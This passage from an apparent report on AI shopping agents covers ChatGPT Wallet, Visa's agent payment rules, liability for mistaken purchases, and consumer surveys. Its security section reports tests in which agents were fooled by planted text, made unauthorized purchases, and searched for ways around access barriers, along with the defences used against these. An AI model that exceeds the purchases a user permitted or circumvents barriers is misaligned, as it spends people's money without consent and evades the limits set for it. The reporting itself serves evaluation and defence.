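Attackers can also try more than once. The security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 attacks, some aimed at unauthorized financial transactions. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

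The software developer Simon Willison argues that 99% is a failing grade in security, because a motivated attacker will find the remaining gap. This standard is fair for an agent with access to someone's savings, but it may be too strict for one with a $50 limit, since card companies already tolerate some fraud.

These results may also not hold for GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI found weaker resistance to jailbreaks, in which users try to talk a model out of its rules, and adjusted both models in response. Jailbreaks are a different kind of attack, but the weaker resistance is a reason not to assume that each new model is safer than the last.

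### Exceeding what the user permitted

An agent can also go too far without any attacker. A customer asks it to compare headphones, for example, and it buys the winner.

OpenAI tests for this in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software. Each task can be completed safely, but OpenAI makes it tricky with ambiguous instructions and items that are easy to confuse. The table gives the rate of unauthorized transactions with and without OpenAI's confirmation policy, its rules for when a model should stop and ask the user.

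| Model | Without the confirmation policy | With the policy, as users get it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

A written policy helped the older models greatly. GPT-6 Astra improved less because it was already careful without one. With the policy, Astra is only slightly better than GPT-5.6 Terra, so users gain less from the newer model than you would expect from the left-hand column. OpenAI designed these tasks to cause mistakes, so a rate of 4.3% is less alarming here than it would be for everyday orders.

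OpenAI also tested what models do when they run into a barrier, such as a message denying access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. A shopping agent that does this might get around a shop's limit of one pair per customer by placing a second order as a guest. OpenAI notes that the test mainly involved low-stakes situations and left out safeguards that would probably have stopped many of the attempts.

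### Defences and what they have achieved

The simplest defence in these studies was a one-sentence warning that Wu and colleagues added to the user's request: "some websites may be scams; check before you pay or share details." Across the three models they tried it on, the share of scams that deceived the agent fell by 24 percentage points. The share of tasks completed on legitimate sites fell by 3 points, which seems a good trade. Telling the agents that the payments were real and irreversible changed the deception rate by only 1 point, so the useful part of the warning was probably the instruction to check.

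OpenAI trains an automated attacker to find weaknesses to planted text before outsiders do. The attacker can read the defending model's private reasoning, which gives it an advantage over real criminals. OpenAI then uses attacks like these in training and credits this approach for GPT-6 Astra's better results.

OpenAI also tries to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. According to LLMBase, the company looks for combinations of untrusted content and risky abilities, such as sending data to a third party. If ChatGPT is about to pass on information from a conversation, a check called Safe URL either asks the user or blocks the transfer. Keeping untrusted content away from risky abilities is harder in shopping, because an agent has to read product pages and reviews to choose headphones and then has to pay for them. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt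 Injection* (2026) describes a stricter Lockdown Mode, but an agent with heavily restricted web access would shop poorly.

OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra whenever it uses tools, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). This monitoring targets misbehaviour by the model, so it might not flag an agent that ends up at a fake shop while following its instructions.

Checks on the merchant should help more with fake shops, if they are fast enough. Wu and colleagues cite research in which Google Safe Browsing, a widely used warning system, flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites and took an average of 4.5 days to do so. A fake shop could take many orders in that time. Visa's Agentic Directory instead lists merchants that Visa has verified, so a shop that opened yesterday would not be on it. An agent that bought only from listed merchants would avoid most fake shops, but it would also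 exclude many honest small ones. Visa has not published figures on how many fake shops the directory keeps out.

Fraud monitoring by Visa and the bank is good at catching stolen cards, but here the real customer's registered agent is paying with the right token. The bank may have little evidence of fraud until other victims complain about the shop. Six large banks have warned that shopping agents could create new fraud risks (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*).

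*A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) proposes rechecking a signed permission against the current state of the order at the moment of purchase. That would help if the price or the seller had changed since the customer agreed, but not if the agent had misrecorded what the customer wanted.

### Which safeguard would catch which failure

The table assumes a spending limit of $150 per purchase, an approval screen like the one in ChatGPT Wallet, and ordinary fraud monitoring by Visa and the bank.

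| What goes wrong | Spending limit | Approval | Fraud monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstands and buys wired headphones for $140 | No | Yes, if the screen describes them correctly and the user reads it | No |
| The agent pays $140 for a pair that costs $90 elsewhere | No | Only if the user knows or checks the other price | No |
| A fake shop takes $90 and ships nothing | No, but it caps the loss | Only if the user sees the seller's name and becomes suspicious | Perhaps, once other victims have complained |
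| A planted review leads the agent to buy a $120 speaker | No, but it caps the loss | Probably, because the customer asked for headphones | Unlikely, since the shop is genuine |
| A planted review leads the agent to a worse pair of headphones | No | Unlikely, because the order looks right | No |
| The agent adds a $25 protection plan to $140 headphones | Yes, because the total is $165 | Yes, if the user notices the extra item | No |
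| The agent adds the same plan to $90 headphones | No, because the total is $115 | Yes, if the user notices the extra item | No |

User approval would catch the most problems, but only if the user is attentive, and participants in Yan's study let many unrequested actions through. OpenAI and Visa also expect to use approval less as customers delegate more. If they do, the agent itself will have to catch problems such as wired headphones and fake shops, since neither a $150 limit nor the bank is likely to stop a $140 mistake.

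## Who pays when an agent purchase goes wrong

If an agent makes a $140 mistake that no safeguard stops, the customer, the shop, one of their banks or OpenAI must pay for it. At present, the customer or the shop usually pays, and OpenAI almost never does. The US, the EU and the UK have no law in force that deals specifically with agent purchases, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), so who pays depends on older payment laws, card network rules and OpenAI's own terms. Chargeflow fights chargebacks for merchants and has a commercial reason to stress their losses.

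### Three meanings of "authorized"

A payment can be called "authorized" because the issuer approved it, because the user consented to it, or because the law makes the user pay for it. A payment usually meets all three definitions or none, but one made by an agent can meet some and not others.

| What happens | Did the issuer approve it? | Did the user consent? | Does the user owe the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
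| The user approves $140 headphones and the payment goes through | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The bank's fraud screening declines the same order | No | Yes | No, because no payment took place |
| A thief adds a stolen card to the thief's own agent | Yes | No | No, or at most a small amount |
| An agent with a $150 limit spends $200 from a debit card | Yes | Not to this purchase | Probably |

The $200 purchase causes the most trouble, because the user never agreed to it and may still have to pay.

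### Visa's rules on agent purchases

The hard case Forestell described in June is a purchase that goes wrong even though the customer meant to buy and the merchant did its job. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend up to $500 with travel merchants and books the wrong flight. The customer wanted a flight, the price was within the limit, and the airline sold the ticket the agent chose.

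Visa's rulebook puts this loss on the customer. Rule 4.1.23.10 of the 24 October 2026 edition makes cardholders responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does, as if they had made the payment themselves, according to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026). Visa first released its framework for agent payments on 18 April, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). If that version already contained this rule, Forestell left it out of the June account of disputes, though customers would want to know about it.

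The rule doesn't fully settle who pays. Visa says its rulebook governs the financial institutions in its system. Customers are not parties to it, and a bank can't use it to take away their rights under federal law. Visa also hasn't told issuers how much weight to give the rule, and disputes over agent purchases still go through the ordinary process.

The outcome of that process depends heavily on what the customer claims. A customer who says "I never agreed to this payment" is claiming fraud. The shop normally bears the loss from fraud in an online sale, but the issuer usually bears it if the payment used an agent token and passed the network's identity checks. If the customer says "The agent bought the wrong thing", Visa would probably treat this as a claim that the goods were not as described. The shop then loses unless it can show that the order matched both its listing and the customer's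 instructions.

It is unclear who would bear the loss from a fraudulent ChatGPT Wallet purchase. The network issues the token only after a fingerprint or face check, which should help the shop avoid the loss. But an agent may type the token into an ordinary checkout form, and the payment could then look like any other online card sale.

### What evidence the rules require

Visa's October rules require an agent provider to verify the customer's identity and get consent before it stores a card or acts on an instruction. Every instruction needs an expiry date. The agent may buy only within the criteria the customer set, and it must use the agent token and pass the customer's details to the shop. An order confirmation has to stay available for at least 120 days. Repeated purchases also need the customer's consent, which lasts until it expires or the customer changes or cancels it.

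These duties apply to the company behind the agent. They don't specify what evidence would win a dispute for a shop, so shops still depend on Visa's older evidence rules. According to TinyFish's *The Dispute File Is the Spec*, those rules require proof that someone verified the cardholder's identity, proof of delivery to a verified address, and proof that the device and card match an earlier undisputed purchase.

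Proof of delivery works as well for an agent's order as for a person's. Matching the device to the customer is harder, because the device and internet address often belong to the agent's operator. A thousand ChatGPT users could appear to be shopping from the same few servers, so a bank couldn't use those details to identify which of them placed the order.

Even a complete file may not settle the dispute. In the wrong-flight case, the order confirmation would prove that the agent bought the ticket, which nobody denies. TinyFish argues that the bank would need to know what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted the request and why it chose that flight. It says the dispute system does not yet collect any of this information.

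Some disputes should be easier to prevent. Visa's Order Insight service shows transaction details to clear up confusion over legitimate charges. That could help a customer who sees an unfamiliar shop on a card statement and has forgotten that an agent bought something there.

### OpenAI's terms

According to Chargeflow's summary of the ChatGPT Wallet terms, OpenAI is not the merchant and does not decide or fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it. OpenAI may share its records of a purchase. The user's approval covers only the merchant, items, amount and delivery details shown before checkout, and a change to a key detail requires new approval. The approval screen should therefore show the seller and the delivery details, which the launch coverage didn't mention.

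OpenAI advertises that users keep their card's existing protections "for eligible disputes". The example in Newsroom America is a defective item, which the merchant is responsible for no matter who ordered it. The promise gives no extra help to a customer whose agent ordered an item that wasn't defective but that the customer didn't want.

In April 2026, American Express announced that it would protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by a registered agent's mistake, provided that the cardholder had approved the agent and the agent had sent a signed record of what the customer wanted. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that this commitment came with a kit for developers of shopping agents. It is unclear whether every ChatGPT Wallet purchase would qualify. For purchases that do, an American Express cardholder would have a much better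 chance of a refund than a Visa cardholder whose agent made the same mistake.

### Credit and debit cards in US law

Two federal regulations limit what American customers lose to unauthorized payments. Regulation Z covers credit cards and Regulation E covers debit cards.

| | Credit card (Regulation Z) | Debit card (Regulation E) |
|---|---|---|
| When a payment is unauthorized | The person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the customer got no benefit from it | The person who made it had no actual authority, and the customer got no benefit from it |
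| The most a customer can lose | $50 | $50 after a prompt report, up to $500 after a late one, and possibly more if the customer waits over 60 days from the bank statement |
| A person to whom the customer gave the card | Depends on the authority that person had or seemed to have | The customer is fully liable, even if the person overspends, until the customer tells the bank to stop |
| The wrong goods arrive | The customer can dispute goods not delivered as agreed | The regulation gives no such right, so the customer relies on a chargeback |

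"Apparent authority" comes from the law of agents, which is older than AI. Suppose a company sends a buyer to a supplier with a private limit of $150. If the supplier reasonably believes that the buyer can spend more, the company may have to pay for a $200 order. By the same reasoning, a customer who registers a shopping agent may have to pay for an order that exceeds the customer's limit if the shop never saw that limit.

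Regulation E is harsher on the customer. Under its official commentary, a customer who lends a card to a relative or co-worker is liable for everything that person spends, even beyond what the customer allowed. If the same rule applies to AI agents, the customer owes the full $200.

Whether it applies is unsettled. The law firm Fenwick and the Consumer Bankers Association both raised the question in 2026, according to Chargeflow. One view is that the customer gave access to OpenAI, which as a company counts as a "person" under the regulation. Another is that the agent is only a tool, so the customer made the payment. The customer pays under either view. The customer's best counterargument is probably that ChatGPT Wallet never gives the agent general access to the account, only a token for one approved purchase, so a payment for anything else is unauthorized.

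Customers have an advantage when the facts are in doubt, because federal law requires the bank to prove that a disputed payment was authorized. A credit card is still safer to give an agent than a debit card, because its protections are broader and the disputed money hasn't already left the customer's bank account.

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviews what it does. A shop can therefore usually hold a customer to an agent's order, even if the customer has a valid complaint against the agent's maker.

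### The EU and the UK

ChatGPT Wallet isn't available in Europe, but customers there would begin a dispute in a stronger position. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. The customer's share of the loss is at most €50 in the EU or £35 in the UK, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A record of the card being used does not necessarily prove that the customer agreed to the payment.

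European law also requires "strong customer authentication" for most online payments. The customer has to pass two separate checks, such as holding a registered phone and giving a fingerprint, and the approval must be tied to a specific amount and payee. If the bank skips a required check, the customer generally owes nothing for an unauthorized payment.

Approving each purchase with Face ID fits this system fairly well, but standing permission doesn't, because a customer who allows "electronics up to $150" hasn't named a payee or an exact amount. Subscriptions avoid this problem because the customer agrees in advance to charges by one known merchant, but an agent may buy from a shop the customer has never heard of.

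Another rule lets customers reclaim an authorized card payment within eight weeks if they didn't agree to an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. This is useful for hotel and car-hire bills, and it might also help someone whose agent spent £1,400 on a flight that usually costs £300, though a bank could argue that the agent agreed to the exact price at checkout.

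Shoppers in the EU and the UK can also return most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, a right that US federal law doesn't provide. It excludes most travel bookings, so it wouldn't help with the flight, but it would often let shoppers return unwanted headphones.

### What regulators have said

American regulators have mostly relied on existing law. On 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents, according to Chargeflow. He also warned companies not to use agents to shield themselves from blame. Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, listed liability among the open problems in a speech that month. Neither man said who should pay for an agent's mistake. In November, Chargeflow could find no guidance on AI agents from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which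 is responsible for Regulations E and Z.

The UK Treasury consulted on whether the rules on consent, customer checks and liability need to change for agent payments. The consultation closed on 6 October, and the Treasury hadn't published a response by mid-November.

The European Commission has gone furthest, proposing the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. Under Article 26, customers would choose whether an agent must ask them to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a set price), or none. An agent's provider would have to disclose any payment for proposing a deal and get the customer's confirmation. Customers would keep their consumer rights even if they let the agent act alone. The proposal is not yet law and doesn't determine who bears the cost of a chargeback, but the settings would at least create a clear record of what the customer chose.

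### Four disputed purchases

Who is likely to pay varies a good deal from case to case. This section covers customers who live in the United States and used a Visa card.

Suppose a customer asks for black headphones and receives white ones. If the order was for black, the shop made the mistake and must pay. If the agent ordered white, the shop delivered what it sold and should win a dispute. The customer's complaint is then against OpenAI, and it is a good one if the approval screen showed black, because the customer didn't approve a white pair. But OpenAI's terms offer no refund, so the customer probably pays, although that may mean only the return postage if the shop accepts returns. The shop could also lose by default, since some shops will decide that a $140 sale isn't worth the work of a dispute.

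Suppose the agent bought a counterfeit pair for $149 from a seller that appeared genuine. The shop should pay because it sold something other than what it advertised, though the customer bears the loss if nobody notices the fake. It doesn't matter much that an agent placed the order. To dispute the charge under Visa's separate category for counterfeit goods, the customer normally needs confirmation from the brand owner, a public authority or an independent expert. If the shop has disappeared, its acquirer has to cover the loss, since Visa holds acquirers responsible for losses incurred by their merchants.

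**Planted text.** An attacker could plant a review that leads an agent to order a $120 speaker from an honest shop, when the customer has given the agent standing permission to buy electronics for up to $150. If the speaker goes to the customer's home, the customer will probably have to return it or pay for it. The purchase was within the permission and the customer received something of value, so it would be hard to call the payment unauthorized under either regulation. If the attacker also changes the delivery address, the case looks much more like ordinary fraud. The issuer would then probably pay if the agent token and identity checks met Visa's conditions; otherwise, the shop probably would. The attacker ought to pay in both cases, but recovering the money would require finding them.

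Suppose an agent has spent $90 a week on groceries for six months, and the customer says they never agreed to purchases without approval. This can't yet happen in ChatGPT Wallet. Once OpenAI allows standing permission, who pays will depend on the consent record. If it shows that the customer passed a fingerprint check and agreed to weekly orders, the customer pays. Without such a record, the card issuer will struggle to prove that the payments were authorized, and the issuer or the shop should bear the loss. The customer's case would be much weaker if they had eaten the groceries. If the orders went to someone else, a debit card customer could still lose money by waiting, because the issuer may not have to refund unauthorized payments made after the 60-day reporting period.

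### Objections from banks, merchants and consumers

Banks fear that they will have to pay for losses caused by other people's software. Quartz reported in June that they were especially concerned about who would be responsible for fraud when an agent uses a cardholder's account. A customer who regrets a purchase could also blame the agent, and the bank might not be able to tell regret from a real mistake. Visa says that agent tokens give issuers more information than they have about most online payments, and that its Agentic Ready programme lets them test agent payments with live cards at real merchants, including the steps of enrolling cards and authorising payments. That should help banks recognise a legitimate agent, but it won't help them tell regret from a mistake.

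Merchants complain that they can do everything right and still lose the sale, the goods and a dispute fee. In a talk for the Merchant Risk Council, Ben-Ami and Kaur (2026) argued that honest mistakes, confusion and buyer's remorse will be a bigger problem than traditional fraud. Visa also considers disputes when deciding which merchants to monitor. In the United States, the threshold is usually a combined fraud and dispute rate of 1.5%, with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month.

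Chargeflow illustrates the risk with invented figures. If customers dispute 0.6% of ordinary orders and 6% of agent orders, a shop that gets a fifth of its orders from agents has an overall dispute rate of 1.68%. Nobody has published a real dispute rate for agent purchases, and 6% may be far too high, particularly while users approve every order.

Agents could give merchants better evidence in disputes, because they can keep detailed records of a purchase and human shoppers don't. Chargebacks911's *Agentic Commerce* says these records could include the customer's instructions, the limits on the purchase, the approvals and even the reasons for the choice. But merchants need access to the records, and Chargeflow says most consent records still don't reach merchants automatically. PYMNTS adds that tokens can link an agent's purchase to a later return or refund, which may settle some complaints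 before they become disputes.

The worry for consumers is that they could lose protections by letting an agent shop for them. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) criticises a payment system that records an agent's spending but doesn't help when the agent buys something the user didn't approve. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants fewer obstacles to agent shopping, has asked for Regulation E to protect customers who use an approved agent. For now, the best answer to the worry is that customers can refuse a bad order on the approval screen, but that will protect them less once they start to delegate.

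All three groups could reasonably ask why OpenAI doesn't pay for its agent's mistakes. It is the only party that can improve the agent, and economists often argue that a loss should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. A shop can't stop ChatGPT from confusing black headphones with white ones. But a promise to refund every disappointing purchase would invite false claims, and OpenAI would have to recover the cost from users or merchants. It could avoid most of that problem by promising refunds only when its own records show that the agent bought something different from what the user approved.

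Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes the split of liability between merchant, issuer and agent platform as largely unresolved for anything beyond straightforward fraud. A large retailer might negotiate a contract that makes the agent's operator pay for the agent's errors, but a small shop is unlikely to get one.

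## Whether people trust and use agents that pay

The specialist press mostly welcomed Visa's deal with OpenAI. PYMNTS's *Visa and OpenAI Unlock Agentic Commerce* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, had the most favourable headline. Axios called the payment tools "foundational infrastructure" that could bring agent purchases closer to wide use, but told readers not to expect ChatGPT to "become Amazon overnight".

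In *ChatGPT Adds Visa Integration for AI-Assisted Purchases*, Grant (2026) thought the partnership could speed up the move from experiments to everyday use. Grant contrasted the enthusiasm of the companies building the infrastructure with the uncertainty about how often people wanted an AI system to buy things for them. eWeek raised a privacy concern, since an agent that does more of the shopping may need to know more about a customer's spending habits and past purchases.

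The harshest headline, "Visa Officially Allowing AI Agents to Go Ham With Your Credit Card", came from the technology site Futurism ("go ham" means to act without restraint). Frank Landymore based the article on the Associated Press story and added, "This will in no way backfire." The headline was misleading because nobody could use the service yet, and the article left out the spending limits and approvals that Visa had promised. But Landymore's main worry, that scammers would fool agents with fake shops, was reasonable, since every model in the *ScamWorld* experiment fell for some fake shops.

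In the interview that Landymore quotes, Forestell said most people were comfortable using AI to find products, but conceded that letting it buy them "requires a whole different level of trust". According to Fortune's version of the story (2026), Visa expected that trust to come from its infrastructure, security and rules.

Axios, eWeek, Grant and Landymore quoted no shoppers, so their articles are poor evidence of what the public thought. Surveys are better evidence if they measure trust in a company separately from willingness to let software spend money.

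### The Visa Trust Index

Visa (2026) released its Trust Index for agentic commerce on 9 September. Harris Poll had surveyed 2,065 US adults for Visa from 26 to 28 May. Of these, 72% had used an AI assistant, but only 23% trusted generative AI to handle payments for them. 61% said they would trust Visa to handle agent purchases, the highest score of any brand in the poll. That share was 68% among people aged 18 to 34 and 71% among frequent AI users.

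Visa paid for the poll and chose what to publish. Its release covers brands in payments, technology and social media but omits the other brands' names and scores. Readers can't tell how far Visa finished ahead of the runner-up, how OpenAI scored, or whether Harris Poll asked about OpenAI.

Harris Poll asked roughly half the sample, between 1,028 and 1,034 people, about each brand. With that many answers, chance would usually move the 61% by no more than about three points. That is precise enough, but it is harder to say what the figure means.

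Visa concluded that confidence "shifts when payments brands come into consideration", but the poll doesn't show this because Harris Poll didn't ask the same question with and without Visa's name. It compared a question about generative AI with one about Visa. If both results hold for US adults, at least 38% would trust Visa with agent purchases but not generative AI with payments.

That is consistent, since a customer might trust Visa to protect a card number and deal with fraud but doubt that ChatGPT would choose the right headphones. Visa's involvement wouldn't remove that doubt. To find out whether it makes people trust ChatGPT more, a pollster could ask half the sample whether they would let ChatGPT buy the headphones, and the other half whether they would let it do so through Visa. The difference between the two groups' answers would measure the effect of the brand.

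The poll also ended 13 days before Visa and OpenAI announced their deal, so it doesn't measure what people thought of the deal. Nor does it support the claim in the title of Visa's release that consumer trust is "accelerating" agentic commerce, because a single poll can't show whether trust is rising or what effect it has. Visa plans to keep tracking opinion, and later polls could at least show a trend.

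The 71% among frequent AI users also has two possible explanations. Using AI may make people more comfortable with agent purchases, or people who trust new technology may use AI more.

### Willingness to let an agent buy

Far fewer people say they would let an agent buy on its own. The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 US consumers in January. They were most willing to let AI make purchase decisions in low-stakes categories such as personal care and household supplies, but the share willing to do so reached only 11%. The sample is small, so the true figure could easily be 8% or 14%. But Gartner doesn't run a payment network, so it has less reason than Visa to want a particular answer.

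In surveys from two payment companies, few people were willing to let an AI agent buy on its own. Mastercard's May 2026 report, *The race for intent, consent & control*, found that 9% of 26,000 people in 16 countries were open to an agent that buys independently within limits they set. ACI Worldwide, which sells payment software, commissioned a survey of fashion shoppers in the United States and Britain. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that only 7% of them would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance. More than half were uncomfortable with AI buying for them at all.

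Companies that sell agent payments published some of these low numbers, but Mastercard also sells tools meant to make agents trustworthy, and a lack of trust gives customers a reason to buy them. The payment companies' findings agree with Gartner's, which is more reassuring than any of the three surveys on its own.

A June survey seems to suggest the opposite. Commerce (2026), which makes software for online shops, and PayPal reported that 64% of UK online shoppers wanted to use agentic AI for shopping. The polling firm Logica Research surveyed 1,000 people in the UK and 2,000 in the United States and Australia. Both sponsors sell services in this market. Commerce's *Two-Thirds of Consumers Are Ready to Try Agentic Shopping* (2026), the wider release on the same survey, adds in its headline that many people "demand human approval before AI can buy".

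That condition explains much of the gap. For example, a shopper may want an agent to find headphones and fill in the delivery address, but insist on approving the order. That shopper could count as a supporter in the Commerce survey and as someone who refuses in ACI's.

ChatGPT Wallet currently works the way this shopper wants, so the shares of 7% to 11% are a better guide to how people would respond to OpenAI's later plan for full delegation. They also fit Yan's experiment, where most people who set rules for an agent told it to ask before spending.

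### People who already use AI to shop

Most consumers don't yet use AI even to choose products. In an April survey by the consulting firm L.E.K. (2026), 70% of respondents had not used AI to research, compare or decide on purchases in the previous three months. Among millennials, 42% had used it, as had 40% of Generation Z but only 13% of baby boomers.

Among people who hadn't shopped with AI, 24% preferred sources they already knew, 17% cited a lack of trust, and only 4% blamed a bad experience. L.E.K. concluded that the barriers were mostly a matter of attitude. The 4% is weak support for that, because people who have never shopped with AI have had little chance to have a bad experience with it.

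People who have shopped with AI are better judges of its quality. TechIntelPro reports on another Gartner survey, of 846 US consumers in late 2025. Of those who had used AI while shopping for a recent purchase, 54% said they had to double-check all the information it gave them. People who check everything will probably not want the agent to skip the approval screen. The models have improved since then, so the figure may be lower now.

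The fashion shoppers ACI surveyed mostly wanted help with prices. Their favourite features were price-drop alerts and comparisons across retailers, each chosen by 35%, while 18% chose personalised suggestions. An assistant can provide any of these without access to a payment card.

Customers also care about what happens after a mistake. In *Agentic Commerce 2026* (2026), a six-country survey by the payment company Checkout.com, 25% of consumers said they would stop using an agent if a purchase was difficult to dispute. Visa's October rule on cardholders' responsibility could test whether they actually would.

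### How many purchases agents make

Agents still account for a tiny share of purchases. On Visa's earnings call of 27 October 2026, chief executive Ryan McInerney said it was "still very early in terms of the number of consumers that are doing this." He also expected agentic commerce to remain very small next to the rest of Visa's business over the following four quarters (Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*). Chief executives seldom play down a new product in front of investors, so the remark is good evidence that few people buy through agents yet.

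Visa processed 281 billion transactions in the year but did not disclose how many came from agents. It could probably count some of these from agent tokens, but would miss orders that agents place through a customer's account at a shop.

Mastercard's May report gives the most specific estimate, that agents account for about 0.4% of online transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value. Hobart-Williams dates Mastercard's use of these figures to July. Mastercard took them from *Agentic Commerce Adoption Benchmarks 2026*, which its source list credits to Presenc AI, not from its own network data. Mastercard doesn't explain how the figures were calculated.

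If the estimate is right, agents are involved in four of every 1,000 online purchases and $2 of every $1,000 spent online. The average agent purchase would then be worth half as much as the average online purchase. That is plausible if people start with cheap items, but it could also result from the estimation method.

Mastercard calls these transactions "agent-mediated" but doesn't define the term. It might include orders that an agent prepared and the customer paid for, in which case agents would start even fewer payments than estimated. The figures also provide very little evidence about ChatGPT because they are global and include China, where Alibaba is connecting its AI assistant to its own shops and payment service.

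Vaughn, in *89% of Merchants Prepare for Agentic Commerce. Only 3% See Agent Transactions*, cites Checkout.com data and writes that 3% of transactions involve AI agents. That is more than seven times Mastercard's estimate. But the headline could also mean that 3% of *merchants* see such transactions. If that is what Checkout.com found, the two figures are compatible, because a merchant with one agent order in a thousand would count toward the 3%.

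Only 23% of merchants can clearly identify both visits and purchases that come from AI, according to PYMNTS's *How 23% of Merchants Captured Retail's Next Agentic Commerce Advantage*. The rest could mistake agents for ordinary customers, or count a sale as an agent purchase when a chatbot only supplied the link.

EMARKETER lowered its sales forecasts in *Retailers hold AI commerce advantage over ChatGPT*, partly because of consumers' "tepid interest" in handing their purchases over to AI.

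### Shopping through ChatGPT and the holiday season

People use ChatGPT much more to choose products than to pay for them. Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026) surveyed 5,241 consumers in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates early in the year. Of the online shoppers among them, 48% had used AI to research their latest purchase, and 30% had used ChatGPT or another OpenAI product.

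Visa's 48% is hard to reconcile with L.E.K.'s survey, in which only 30% had used AI for any purchase in three months. Visa's figure covers only online shoppers and includes two countries outside the United States, which may partly explain the difference. Even by L.E.K.'s lower figure, people who consult AI far outnumber the purchases that agents make.

Traffic from AI services to shops is also growing quickly. It rose 393% for US retail websites in the first quarter of 2026, according to Adobe data cited by Universal Commerce Protocol Blog (2026). Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, reported in July that shopping journeys beginning with a question to an AI system had tripled in a year.

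The customer still pays on the shop's website, so these are referrals, not agent purchases. Growth in referrals could even mean that customers like the current arrangement and see no need to let an agent pay.

"Influence" is an even looser measure, because a sale might count as influenced even if the customer would have bought the same product without AI. State of AI's *Agentic Commerce* reports that Salesforce attributed about 20% of global online holiday sales in 2025, or $262 billion, to the influence of AI and agents. Rubail Birwadker of Visa used the same kind of measure when he told Axios that what people learn from AI models influences more than one in five transactions.

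AI influences far more sales than agents take part in. Salesforce's figures imply total online holiday sales of about $1.3 trillion. If Mastercard's 0.2% had applied to that season, agents would have had a part in $2.6 billion of sales, one hundredth of what Salesforce credited to AI. The comparison is rough because the two estimates cover different periods, but it shows that treating influenced sales as agent purchases would greatly overstate how much agents buy.

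The 2026 holiday season, which is still under way, will be a poor test of ChatGPT Wallet because few people can use it yet. Unlike a large rise in referrals this December, a count of payments made with agent tokens would show whether people are letting agents pay. The card networks are in the best position to publish that count.

### Will use grow as it did for online shopping?

Payment companies often answer doubts about agents by pointing to earlier changes in how people shop and pay. Mastercard says that typing card details into a website once felt reckless, and that people grew used to it as encryption, fraud controls and refunds made the risk manageable. It says much the same about contactless cards and mobile wallets. Oliver Jenkyn, a group president at Visa, also compares agents with online and mobile shopping.

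Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, says consumers will have to gain confidence in agents through use, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026). That seems plausible, because most people in these surveys had probably never let an agent pay, and people are bad at predicting how they will feel about a product they haven't tried. Today's volumes are also low partly because most ChatGPT users can't use the wallet.

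The comparison has a serious weakness, because customers who use an agent also have to trust software to choose what they buy. Early online shoppers made their own choices and were mainly afraid that someone would steal their card details. Card networks could calm that fear by refunding fraud, but a fraud refund doesn't help someone whose agent bought the wrong headphones.

This history is also selective. Online shopping and mobile wallets come to mind because they succeeded. Shoppers didn't take to Instant Checkout, even though it had a famous brand, a huge audience and secure payments.

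Even if agent purchases grow as online shopping did, they may take decades to become important. According to Activant Capital's *Agentic Commerce (1/3)* (2026), an investor's analysis, online sales make up about one in six US retail dollars after 25 years of steady growth, an average gain of about two-thirds of a percentage point a year. At that pace, agents would account for a little over 3% of sales after five years and would need more than 22 years to reach 15%. Yet 38% of merchants in the PYMNTS survey expected agent purchases to exceed 15% of sales within two years.

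Growth will probably be uneven too. Activant Capital expects agents to dominate some categories and matter less in others. Mastercard thinks people will first delegate chores such as groceries, subscriptions and insurance renewals, and keep more of their luxury shopping for themselves. Some shoppers enjoy buying. "We want to be the ones to make that final click," Dan Coates, a product director at ACI Worldwide, told Sataua.

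Groceries and household supplies are a sensible place to start, but Gartner found that only 11% of people were willing in January to delegate even low-stakes purchases like these.

Mastercard warns that early failures could limit how widely agents are used. People may judge agents by their first unwanted substitution, hidden fee or difficult dispute, and then add approval steps or limit agents to cheap items. OpenAI's decision to start by requiring approval for every purchase therefore looks wise, because customers can catch mistakes while they are still deciding whether to trust the wallet.

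Mastercard has been less cautious. Sataua reports that on 17 September the company introduced a virtual card that an agent can use without the cardholder's approval for each purchase, although cardholders can still require approval or restrict the amount and the retailers. The company said it was "a matter of when, not if" people would use such things. Mastercard could provide better evidence than any of these surveys by publishing how many customers leave approval switched off after a few months.

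## Who stands to earn from the deal

Agents make so few purchases that nobody can be earning much from them yet. If the number grows, Visa would collect a small fee on each payment, and OpenAI could charge merchants, advertisers or its own subscribers. The banks that issue the cards would also earn money, and on an ordinary credit card sale they receive much more than Visa does.

### Possible sources of income

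| Income | Who earns it | Who pays it | What is known about ChatGPT purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
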